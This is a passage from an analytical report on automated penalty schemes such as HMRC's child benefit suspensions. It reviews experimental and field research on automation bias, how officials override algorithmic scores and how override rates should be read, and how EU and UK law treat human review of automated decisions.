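That assessment makes sense for a letter asking for evidence, but is harder to accept for one announcing that the money has already stopped. HMRC argued in an internal document that suspending payments first would protect public funds and have the effect of "prompting customers to contact us to confirm their eligibility," according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Suspension probably did prompt people to make contact, judging by the more than 22,500 calls HMRC handled, but a warning that payments would stop in a month might have had much the same effect.

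Savings have so far been smaller than planned. HMRC expected £128 million from the first year and now estimates £60 million from the first rollout. The £60 million works out at about £6,300 per ineligible claimant, which is more than two and a half years of benefit for a family with two children. The estimate therefore seems to depend heavily on how long HMRC assumes the wrong payments would have continued. HMRC had projected £366 million over five years, but in September 2026 Marks expected savings below the £350 million in the government's published plans.

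To make up some of the difference, HMRC has proposed a return to searching a longer period for absences. It says it would exclude people whose time abroad came before their claim. That would fix one fault in the five-year search, but the search would still include parents who left for a few months during a claim and have long since returned.

HMRC apologised to the people it had wrongly suspended and backdated their payments. It cannot say how long they waited on average, because it did not keep the data. It also offered compensation for financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200, about £63 each. HMRC cites the low compensation and the low number of complaints as evidence about claimants' experience. But people had to ask for compensation and show their loss or distress, and fewer than 1 in 250 of those wrongly suspended received any. *HMRC must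 apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, the press release for the National Audit Office's report, understates the number affected. Its figure of "over 8000" eligible people suspended without warning leaves out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared afterwards.

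## Controlled experiments on whether people follow wrong automated advice

HMRC's staff usually had no evidence in front of them that a match was wrong, so their mistakes can't show whether people ignore such evidence. Controlled experiments can test this directly. Early ones used flight simulators. More recent ones have tested civil servants and benefits caseworkers, and some of their results seem to contradict the earlier work.

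### Simulated flights with an unreliable aid

In 1999 Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment that later researchers often cite as evidence of automation bias. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed certain points on a map, and watched several gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that told them when to respond and what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and the map were always correct.

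The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events in the flights and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unprompted events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

The aid still improved the students' results on average. Students who had it handled about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those who didn't. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it handled 83 correctly and those without it 72, which leaves roughly 6 and 12 correct responses on the 12 events where it was wrong. A wrong instruction corresponds to a wrong flag in a penalty scheme, so software could make an agency's staff more accurate overall while leading them to penalise more innocent people.

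On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, but later said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not have been enough to diagnose a fire.

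Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If caseworkers do the same, even an honest file note explaining why they approved a flag may be poor evidence that they checked it.

Skitka then tested possible remedies on 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. Pairs made as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify each one. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, compared with 64 percent after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events the aid failed to flag.

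The result for pairs counts less against schemes such as Queensland's, where two officials review each case, than it seems to, because only one student in each pair could press the buttons and the other had multiplication problems to do.

### When the contrary evidence is in plain view

People might follow a computer's wrong advice because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look at it and trust the computer more. To separate these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine flying an aircraft with engine trouble. The computer recommended shutting down one engine, while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices, knowing each time how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

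They generally followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Nor did another 69 students in a similar test about a car. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and discounting them. That seems plausible, but the imagined scenarios also removed the steering and the time pressure, so they don't show which of these changes mattered most.

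Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, also let participants see the evidence that contradicted the advice. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants acted as school board members and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, a table showed a short written assessment from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the rest read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95 percent accurate.

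The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to decide whether to believe the score or the assessment. Most dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment, and few in any group dismissed the one with the lowest score.

| Participants | Score from an algorithm | Score from human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
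| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected people to follow the algorithm more than they followed the human experts, but found no sign of this. The two differences among citizens were small enough to be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than the human experts.

The timing probably affected the civil servants' answers. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and a third of them named the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent followed the human experts, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits the idea that the scandal had made people wary, although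 a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

These results do not show that officials are immune to automation bias as this field usually defines it. The experiment compared an algorithm with a human expert, so it would find no difference if people deferred to both equally. The task also had no correct answer, whereas in the flight simulator the gauges were always right and following the aid against them was a mistake. A board member who believes that a score is 95 percent accurate has a reasonable argument for following it.

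### Following advice that matches a stereotype

In the second and third experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also gave the lowest-scoring teacher a common Moroccan surname instead of a typical Dutch one for half of the participants. Among the 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.6 percent dismissed the teacher with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

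The evidence for this is fairly thin. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which covers only effects in the predicted direction. Most of it also came from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. They dismissed the Moroccan-named teacher twice as often (12.9 against 6.2 percent), while the gap for the algorithm's score was one percentage point (11.6 against 10.6). The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but the experiment gives little support to the narrower claim that people follow an algorithm selectively.

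The civil servants did the opposite. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5 percent dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan name and 8.3 percent dismissed the one with the Dutch name. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also accept that some participants may have given the answer they thought they should, especially as the invitation came from a survey panel with links to the government.

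Green and Chen (2019) asked members of the public to read details of arrests in the United States and predict whether each defendant would reoffend. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) ran a similar experiment, in which participants did not significantly change their predictions after seeing a score, even when the researchers told them how accurate it was or rewarded correct answers. Neither team gave participants separate evidence that contradicted the score, so both measured how much a score influences people, which is not quite the same as automation bias.

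If reviewers in a penalty scheme followed flags selectively, the overall override rate would not show it. They could reject most of the wrong flags against one group and approve most of those against another, and the average would still look acceptable.

### Correcting the wrong recommendations

A reviewer who often overrides the software can still make its results worse. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that software flags 100 people, 40 of them wrongly, and a reviewer rejects 20 of the flags. If all 20 are wrong flags, the number of errors falls from 40 to 20. If the reviewer picks at random, with the same 20 percent override rate, about 8 of the rejected flags will be wrong and 12 right. Then 32 innocent people are still penalised and 12 guilty people are not, so the number of errors rises to about 44.

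Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that people may be bad at choosing which recommendations to change. In their online experiment, 292 participants made predictions and could take a recommendation from an algorithm or from another, equally accurate participant. Participants who had to accept the recommendation unchanged chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. The share was 7 percentage points higher among those who could adjust it.

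However, Sele and Chugunova found that people were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, and that their involvement made the final decisions less accurate. One possible reason is that the cases an algorithm gets badly wrong are also hard for people, so they have no firm view of their own to compare with the recommendation. Some wrong flags may involve such cases, for example when a claimant's work history is unusual.

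Sele and Chugunova expect the result to vary with the system's reliability, the reviewer's expertise, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information the algorithm used. The Dutch tax officials who saw only a risk score could not see that information.

### Caseworkers with a good or bad chatbot

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, who had an average of four years' experience. These caseworkers help people apply for food stamps and other benefits but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

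Thirty-one caseworkers answered without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion from a chatbot with every question. The researchers had written the right and wrong suggestions in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each person from 53 to 100 percent.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped caseworkers a little on average, but a wrong suggestion made them much less likely to answer that question correctly. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had used wrong suggestions, caseworkers without help got 38 percent right. A wrong suggestion reduced this to about 20 percent, and a correct one raised it to 73 percent. If those effects held at any level of chatbot accuracy, a chatbot would have to be wrong more than about two-thirds of the time to lower caseworkers'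 overall score on these questions.

On easy questions, the chatbot would become harmful at a much lower error rate. Caseworkers without help got at least 75 percent of these questions right, and wrong suggestions cut accuracy by about two-thirds. If accuracy starts at 75 percent, a wrong suggestion lowers it by 50 points and a correct one can raise it by no more than 25, so a chatbot that is wrong more than a third of the time would do net harm. These numbers are rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. Still, expertise seems to offer limited protection, because many caseworkers gave up an answer they would probably have got right.

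The caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, and their estimates of a chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its actual accuracy (a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). They reported following about 70 percent of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. This explains why caseworkers with a perfect chatbot still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. They trusted the chatbot too much on some questions and too little on others.

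Caseworkers were not supposed to look anything up, so they had only their own knowledge of the rules to tell them a suggestion was wrong. A caseworker handling a real case could consult the policy manual. The experiment's suggestions were also more accurate than the flags in many penalty schemes. Even its worst chatbot was right more than half the time, while most of the flags in California's freeze and in HMRC's first full rollout were wrong.

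### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see the advice first may look for reasons to agree with it, while those who have already settled on an answer at least have to notice when the advice disagrees. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, had participants answer before seeing the advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

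Participants had up to 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI system or a human analyst, whether this adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct.

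When the AI's advice was wrong and the picture was clear enough to show it, members of the public switched to the wrong answer an estimated 18 percent of the time, and cadets 8 percent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while this description made almost no difference to the public. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description of the testing is true.

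Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference. The comparison can't establish this, because the cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They did better than the public in the practice rounds (77 percent correct compared with 52 percent), and although the analysis adjusted for this, other differences may remain. The public participants also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots became common.

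The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure seems to include people who kept a first answer that already agreed with the advice, and so rejected nothing. It covers 516 trials by cadets, close to the roughly 524 that the design would have produced with a clear picture and AI advice of any kind, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. The figure therefore may not show that excessive distrust is a bigger problem than excessive trust.

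Everyone in this experiment judged first, so it can't show whether the order made a difference. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the two orders, but in a simulation without human participants. Four language models played officials reviewing welfare claims, while a mathematical model tracked their attention and their trust in an algorithm's recommendations. Across 16,070 decisions, the simulated officials corrected a smaller share of the algorithm's errors in routine cases when they saw its recommendation before forming a provisional view. The difference ranged from 17 to 43 percentage points, depending on the language model.

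In the simulation, a more accurate algorithm also made reviewers more dependent on it in unusual cases, but only when they saw its advice first. The paper presents these results as hypotheses to test in experiments with people, not as estimates of human behaviour. Language models might respond to the order of information in a prompt for reasons unrelated to how an official reads a file. The natural next step would be to give caseworkers cases with known right answers and randomly assign them to judge before or after seeing a flag.

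### Why the results differ

People followed bad or contradicted advice at rates ranging from 5 to about 70 percent. The rates were highest where people had to search for the contrary evidence or remember it.

| Participants | Evidence against the advice | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Students with a flight aid (Skitka) | Gauges and a map that they had to check while steering | 65% |
| Benefits caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | Their own knowledge of the rules | About 70% |
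| Young members of the public (Kahn and colleagues) | A picture they had just judged | 18% |
| Military cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | A picture they had just judged | 8% |
| Dutch citizens (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | A written assessment beside the score | 11% |
| Dutch civil servants (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc) | A written assessment beside the score | 5% |

The rows measure slightly different things. The caseworkers' figure is their own estimate and covers correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. The Dutch figures are for algorithmic scores that were not necessarily wrong. But the differences are large and consistent with what Skitka found when she put the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side. In a benefits office, a payslip on the third page of a scanned attachment is more like the gauges than like the written assessment.

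A system's accuracy also affects automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who have checked many correct outputs have little reason to expect an error in the next. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc explain their own results in a related way, noting that few of their Dutch participants had much experience of algorithms, whereas pilots use reliable automation every day. They expect that officials may defer more to algorithms as they get used to them.

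Better software would usually still be worth having. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, so 150 innocent people receive a penalty. If improved software produces only 50 wrong flags per 1,000, but reviewers trust it so much that they catch only 5 of them, 45 innocent people receive one. The human check now contributes very little, however, and the agency shouldn't count on it if the software's accuracy later drops.

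Workload is probably another reason the students made so many errors in the flight simulator. They had to steer continuously, while the Dutch participants had to read a single table. But none of the experiments with people described here varied workload on its own, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of having to search for the evidence.

There is only limited evidence that holding people accountable makes them check automated advice more carefully. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper on two experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to verify it and made fewer errors. However, when Mosier and colleagues deliberately made some pilots more accountable, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. The link appeared only when they compared pilots by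 how accountable they said they felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case telling a careless reviewer that they will have to answer for mistakes might achieve little. In an agency, it could also lead managers to discourage overrides, as it did in Poland's employment offices.

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as Kahn and colleagues describe it, found that explanations of automated recommendations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. The review found that designs that got people to check the output independently worked best. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting the relevant policy word for word, so that a caseworker can compare the recommendation with the rule. They are testing whether this improves accuracy, and they warn that it depends on caseworkers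 having the time and motivation to read the quotation.

### The hundredth file of the day

All of these tasks were short. The students in the first flight experiment flew for a little over an hour, the cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and the Dutch participants made one decision. The caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question, or roughly half an hour in total. Even so, they answered faster as the test went on, and 37 percent failed a question designed to check whether they were reading the instructions closely. Gosciak and colleagues kept those who failed in their main results because they thought divided attention was closer to real working conditions.

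A caseworker on the hundredth file of the day may be more tired than a participant in an experiment, and has had months to form habits. They may have learned that most flags are right, or that nobody tells them when one was wrong. Clearing a flag may take a written justification and a manager's signature, while approving it takes a click. Unlike the participants, a caseworker may also have to explain to an auditor why they let a fraudster go.

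Real work might not make people follow the software more. The participants knew that nobody would lose their rent money if they chose wrongly. Caseworkers know that someone could, so they may take more care. They also learn from experience where a particular system tends to fail, which participants can't do in half an hour.

The experiments also tested a narrower task than reviewers face. Participants had to decide using only what was on the screen or what they already knew. They could not telephone the person concerned, which is how staff in Michigan and Australia often discovered that the file was wrong.

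## Field studies of officials who work with algorithmic scores

Researchers have studied several groups of officials making real decisions. These officials, who can often find out things that are not on the screen, frequently depart from what an algorithm suggests and sometimes make better decisions as a result. Few of the studies concern penalties. Most cover child protection, job counselling or university admissions, where officials allocate limited staff time or places and a score is one piece of information among several.

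### Better decisions without following the score

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports the strongest evidence, which comes from a randomised trial in the child protection service of a large Colorado county. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers discusses the report and decides whether to send an investigator. The service can't visit every family, and the teams choose to investigate about 30 percent of reports.

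The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the service was to place them in foster care within two years. The likelihood was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1 and 48 percent for a score of 20. The score summarised the family's past contact with the service, which the workers could already look up, and did not reflect the new allegation. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For a randomly chosen group of households, the teams could consult the score if they wished, and they wrote it down in at least 73 percent of cases.

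Grimon and Mills then followed the children through hospital records. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17. This result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with effects ranging from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the method of combining them. The score probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

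The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not follow the score. They investigated about as many families as before and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Children whom teams with access to the score decided not to investigate also had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, although that difference was only marginally significant.

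The teams' notes offer a possible explanation for this. Teams with access to the score were somewhat more likely to mention siblings and custody, and for children with a longer history they used more words such as "new" and "prior." Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from having to piece together the family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the researchers could not rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have had the same effect.

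They also used the trial's data to estimate what would have happened if the service had investigated only the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, this rule would have done no better than the teams that had the score, and the service would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. The researchers could not test the rule directly, because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score.

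The score may also have corrected a bias in the workers' judgment. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-average risk far more often than other children with similar scores, but with it the rates were about the same. Only 170 of the children were Black, so this finding needs repeating in a larger group.

### Which scores officials act on

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 similar meetings, recorded in Douglas County, Colorado, after the county introduced a comparable tool. The teams discussed 207 reports and had access to the score for only some of them. For those reports, they read the file, discussed the case and formed a view before looking at the score.

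Workers moved on when the score matched their own assessment. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a worker questioned such a score. Workers had little use for scores in the middle of the range, because they had only two options, to investigate or not. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant.

The workers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but when such a score contradicted their judgment, they usually looked for a fault in the tool. For example, one team declined to investigate a child with a score of 19 because the concerns behind the score were old and the service had already looked into them. The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both cases the score was high (16 and 20) and the team became more cautious about leaving the family alone.

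Some of the workers' objections were sound, since the tool did leave out the new report. Others rested on a misunderstanding, as workers often assumed that the score reflected parents' criminal records, which the tool did not use. They had received three hours of training, but some admitted that they hadn't read the materials. Officials can therefore override a score for bad reasons as well as good ones, and a confident explanation does not show that the reason is good.

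The researchers also found no significant link between scores and decisions across the reports, but with so few cases, this is weak evidence that no link exists. Their estimate is compatible with a ten-point higher score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation or cutting them by more than half. The workers also knew that researchers were filming them, which may have made them more careful to give reasons.

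The way a score is displayed may also affect decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where the screen showed a colour as well as a score. They compared cases just on either side of each colour boundary, which had almost the same estimated risk. Teams were more likely to investigate cases that had just crossed from orange into red. This fits the attention that Douglas County's workers paid to extreme scores. But teams were less likely to investigate cases that had just crossed from the lowest category into the next one. That is hard to explain, so the result for red may also be less reliable than it looks.

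Haim and Vaithianathan report, as their main result, that the tool led teams to choose a less intrusive assessment over a formal investigation in some low-risk cases. They also report that its effects faded over time, even though teams consulted it more often. This evidence is weak. Before adjustment for other differences between cases, formal investigations of low-risk families were about 16 percentage points less common when teams used the tool. With the fullest set of adjustments, the difference shrinks to about one point, and formal investigations were six points more common for families in the lowest risk category.

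A more basic problem is that the study could not make the comparison its abstract describes, between morning teams, which could see the score, and afternoon teams, which could not, before and after the tool was introduced. According to its limitations section, the timestamps were too unreliable. Vaithianathan has also led the development of such tools, and so has an interest in how they perform.

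*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a selective US university that tested whether the exact score an official sees sways the official. The researchers built two models that predicted an applicant's chance of admission on a scale from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants because they had learned from slightly different past data. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, so the researchers could vary the score without showing anyone a deliberately bad one.

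Where the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model made little difference to decisions. They may be right, but only about 4 percent of these applicants were admitted, so 0.42 points is roughly a tenth more admissions. The data are also consistent with an increase of about a quarter, which would matter to applicants. In 72 percent of the disagreements, the scores differed by only one or two steps on the scale.

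Lee and colleagues also point out that two kinds of behaviour would produce the same result. The officers may have largely ignored the scores, or they may have relied on them while treating a 6 and a 7 as much the same. In the second case, they might still follow a score that was badly wrong.

### When a prediction changes who gets the blame

Officials in Switzerland responded to an algorithm in the opposite way to the one intended. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analyses an experiment that the canton of Fribourg's employment service ran in 2013 and 2014. The service wanted to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. Its 86 caseworkers first recorded how long they expected each job seeker to be out of work. They then saw an algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of the 3,183 job seekers.

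The extra help went to the job seekers with the best prospects. When the algorithm predicted 90 days of unemployment or less, officials who saw the prediction were about six percentage points more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. These job seekers were also about seven percentage points more likely to find work within three months, with no sign that they took worse-paid jobs. People predicted to be unemployed for a long time, whom the service had meant to help, got no more meetings than before.

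Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were protecting themselves from blame. Supervisors monitor how long people stay unemployed, but normally can't tell whether a long spell reflects a difficult case or a lazy caseworker. A prediction on file gives supervisors something to compare the result with. If the algorithm predicted 60 days and the person is still looking for work after 120, the caseworker has to explain the difference.

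In a simple version of their model, supervisors accept any spell no longer than the prediction, *p*, and the caseworker expects the person to need *b* days without extra help. To avoid blame, the caseworker has to shorten the spell by a fraction 1 − *p*/*b*. If *b* is 100 days and the algorithm predicts 80, the caseworker must shorten the spell by a fifth. If the algorithm predicts 120 days, there is no pressure to do anything extra. If it predicts 20, the target may seem so unrealistic that trying harder is pointless. The pressure is therefore greatest when the prediction is short but achievable.

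Fear of blame fits the finding that caseworkers added the most meetings when a prediction of a short unemployment spell matched their own expectation. A preference for easy clients does not seem to explain this, because when caseworkers had no prediction, they did not give more meetings to the people they expected to find work quickly. However, the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so it can't confirm that fear of blame was the reason.

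The predictions were also very poor, explaining less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3 percent. Evidently, officials can change what they do in response to predictions that contain almost no information.

Fribourg's caseworkers could also sanction people who broke the rules for receiving benefits, so this experiment comes closer to penalties than the others. Seeing a prediction changed the share of people sanctioned in the first 90 days by only half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. This is only mildly reassuring, because the algorithm predicted how long someone would be unemployed, not whether they had broken a rule, so its predictions gave caseworkers no obvious reason to punish anyone.

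In a penalty scheme, fear of blame would probably push officials towards approving flags. If an official clears a flagged claimant who turns out to be a fraudster, the file shows that the official disregarded a warning. An official who approves a wrong flag can put part of the blame on the software, and nobody may find out unless the claimant appeals. Arni and Körtner cite work by Albright that describes a similar incentive in American bail decisions, where judges followed an algorithm's recommendations partly because doing so protected them if a released defendant reoffended.

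### Software that drafts questions for claimants

An algorithm can also help officials gather evidence. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department to test software for adjudicators who handle unemployment claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator writes follow-up questions to one or both of them. The software suggested topics and drafted questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

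The researchers ran a randomised trial using real claims from the department's files, and the department's quality reviewers assessed the questions. Questions written with the software were substantially better than those in the old files, and the adjudicators rated the software highly. But adjudicators who worked without it in the same trial did just as well and were no slower. The software may have made adjudicators' work more alike.

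The unaided adjudicators therefore seem to have done better than the old files too. They may have had more time than usual, or taken more care because they knew someone would assess their questions. An agency that only compared results from the software with its own past results and asked staff whether they liked the software would have concluded that it worked. The trial also used past claims, so it couldn't show whether claimants would have answered the new questions or whether their answers would have changed any decisions.

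### Why approving accusations is different

The child protection teams had information and time that reviewers in penalty schemes often lack. They had a new report that the algorithm had not seen, so they could disagree with the score for reasons unrelated to its quality. In HMRC's first full rollout, staff had little beyond the travel match itself. Douglas County's workers spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, while reviewers in Baltimore had about 24 seconds for each speeding ticket.

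The score also meant something different from a fraud flag. A score of 19 means that children with similar histories often end up in foster care, not that anyone has done something wrong. A team can therefore decide against an investigation without declaring the score wrong. A fraud flag implies that a specific person broke a rule, so a reviewer who clears it has to conclude that the software made a mistake. Most reports to the Colorado service also ended without an investigation, whereas many penalty schemes normally end in a penalty.

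These differences plausibly explain why officials in the field studies departed from scores so readily, but none of the studies tested them. A test would need to vary how much extra information officials have, or how easily they can reject a score, while keeping the algorithm the same. Lee and colleagues similarly warn that officials who lack expertise or discretion, or whose managers reward compliance, might respond very differently from those in their study.

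Studies of criminal courts are closer to the case of penalties, and their results are mixed. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac, in which judges received a risk score when sentencing people for felonies. Defendants with higher scores got longer sentences, and those with lower scores got shorter ones. The judges also used their discretion, for example by showing leniency to young defendants with high scores, and they relied on the scores less over time. In a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues, a risk assessment had little overall effect on judges' pretrial decisions.

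Judges have far more independence than benefits caseworkers and usually hear from the defendant or a lawyer. If scores still influenced the length of prison sentences in Virginia, an agency shouldn't assume that its own staff will resist their influence.

### How to read an override rate

Agencies that want to show that their reviewers are doing a real job may point to how often they override the software, and critics may cite a low rate as proof that the review is a formality. The rate alone can't settle this. Suppose that two agencies each send 1,000 flags to reviewers, who reject 20 of them. (The numbers are invented.)

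| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, passive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Flags reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong flags | 20 | 400 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers reject | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Innocent people penalised | 0 | 380 |

Both agencies would report an override rate of 2 percent. Telling them apart requires finding out how many of the approved flags were wrong, for example by thoroughly investigating a random sample. Knowing how the office works also helps. In Poland's employment offices, some managers discouraged overrides, so a low rate would have been poor evidence that the software's classifications were right.

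A high rejection rate, like that of Queensland's camera reviewers, is good evidence that reviewers aren't approving every flag, but it isn't good evidence that the flags they approve are correct.

It is more useful to know whether officials override the right cases. Lee and colleagues describe a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a child welfare hotline where some of the risk scores shown to workers were incorrect. Workers were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation in those cases, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Sele and Chugunova found the opposite in their online experiment. One likely reason is that the hotline workers had other information about the family and experience with similar cases.

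Overrides can also help one group and harm another. According to Lee and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues found that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated from the 20 percentage points that the algorithm alone would have produced to 9. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges overrode bail recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones.

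Even when a decision agrees with the algorithm, the agreement may not be evidence that the software influenced it. Transcripts from Douglas County show workers deciding not to investigate before they looked at the score. When the score turned out to be low, the official record would show a decision in line with the algorithm.

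## What the law counts as human review

Courts and regulators, like researchers, struggle to tell a reviewer who agrees with the software from one who simply follows it. In the European Union, whether a penalty is lawful can depend on this difference. In American law, who made the decision matters less than whether the agency warned the person and heard their side first. The United Kingdom followed the European rule until February 2026 and now permits most automated decisions, as long as people can challenge them.

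### The EU rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, it applies when there is a decision about a person, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit is a legal effect, so a fine, a benefit debt or a wage deduction would almost certainly qualify. Disputes tend to be about whether there was a decision and whether it rested solely on automated processing.

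If software flags a claimant and an official then investigates properly, the official makes the decision. Article 22 may therefore offer little protection against a biased model that only chooses whom to investigate, like the Dutch childcare benefit model, although being investigated is itself a burden.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

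Suppose an agency buys fraud scores from a vendor and its officials approve 98 of every 100 suspensions the scores suggest. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score could count as the decision if the agency draws "strongly" on it, even though an official signed each suspension. But the court did not define "strongly," and a high approval rate alone can't show whether the agency meets that standard.

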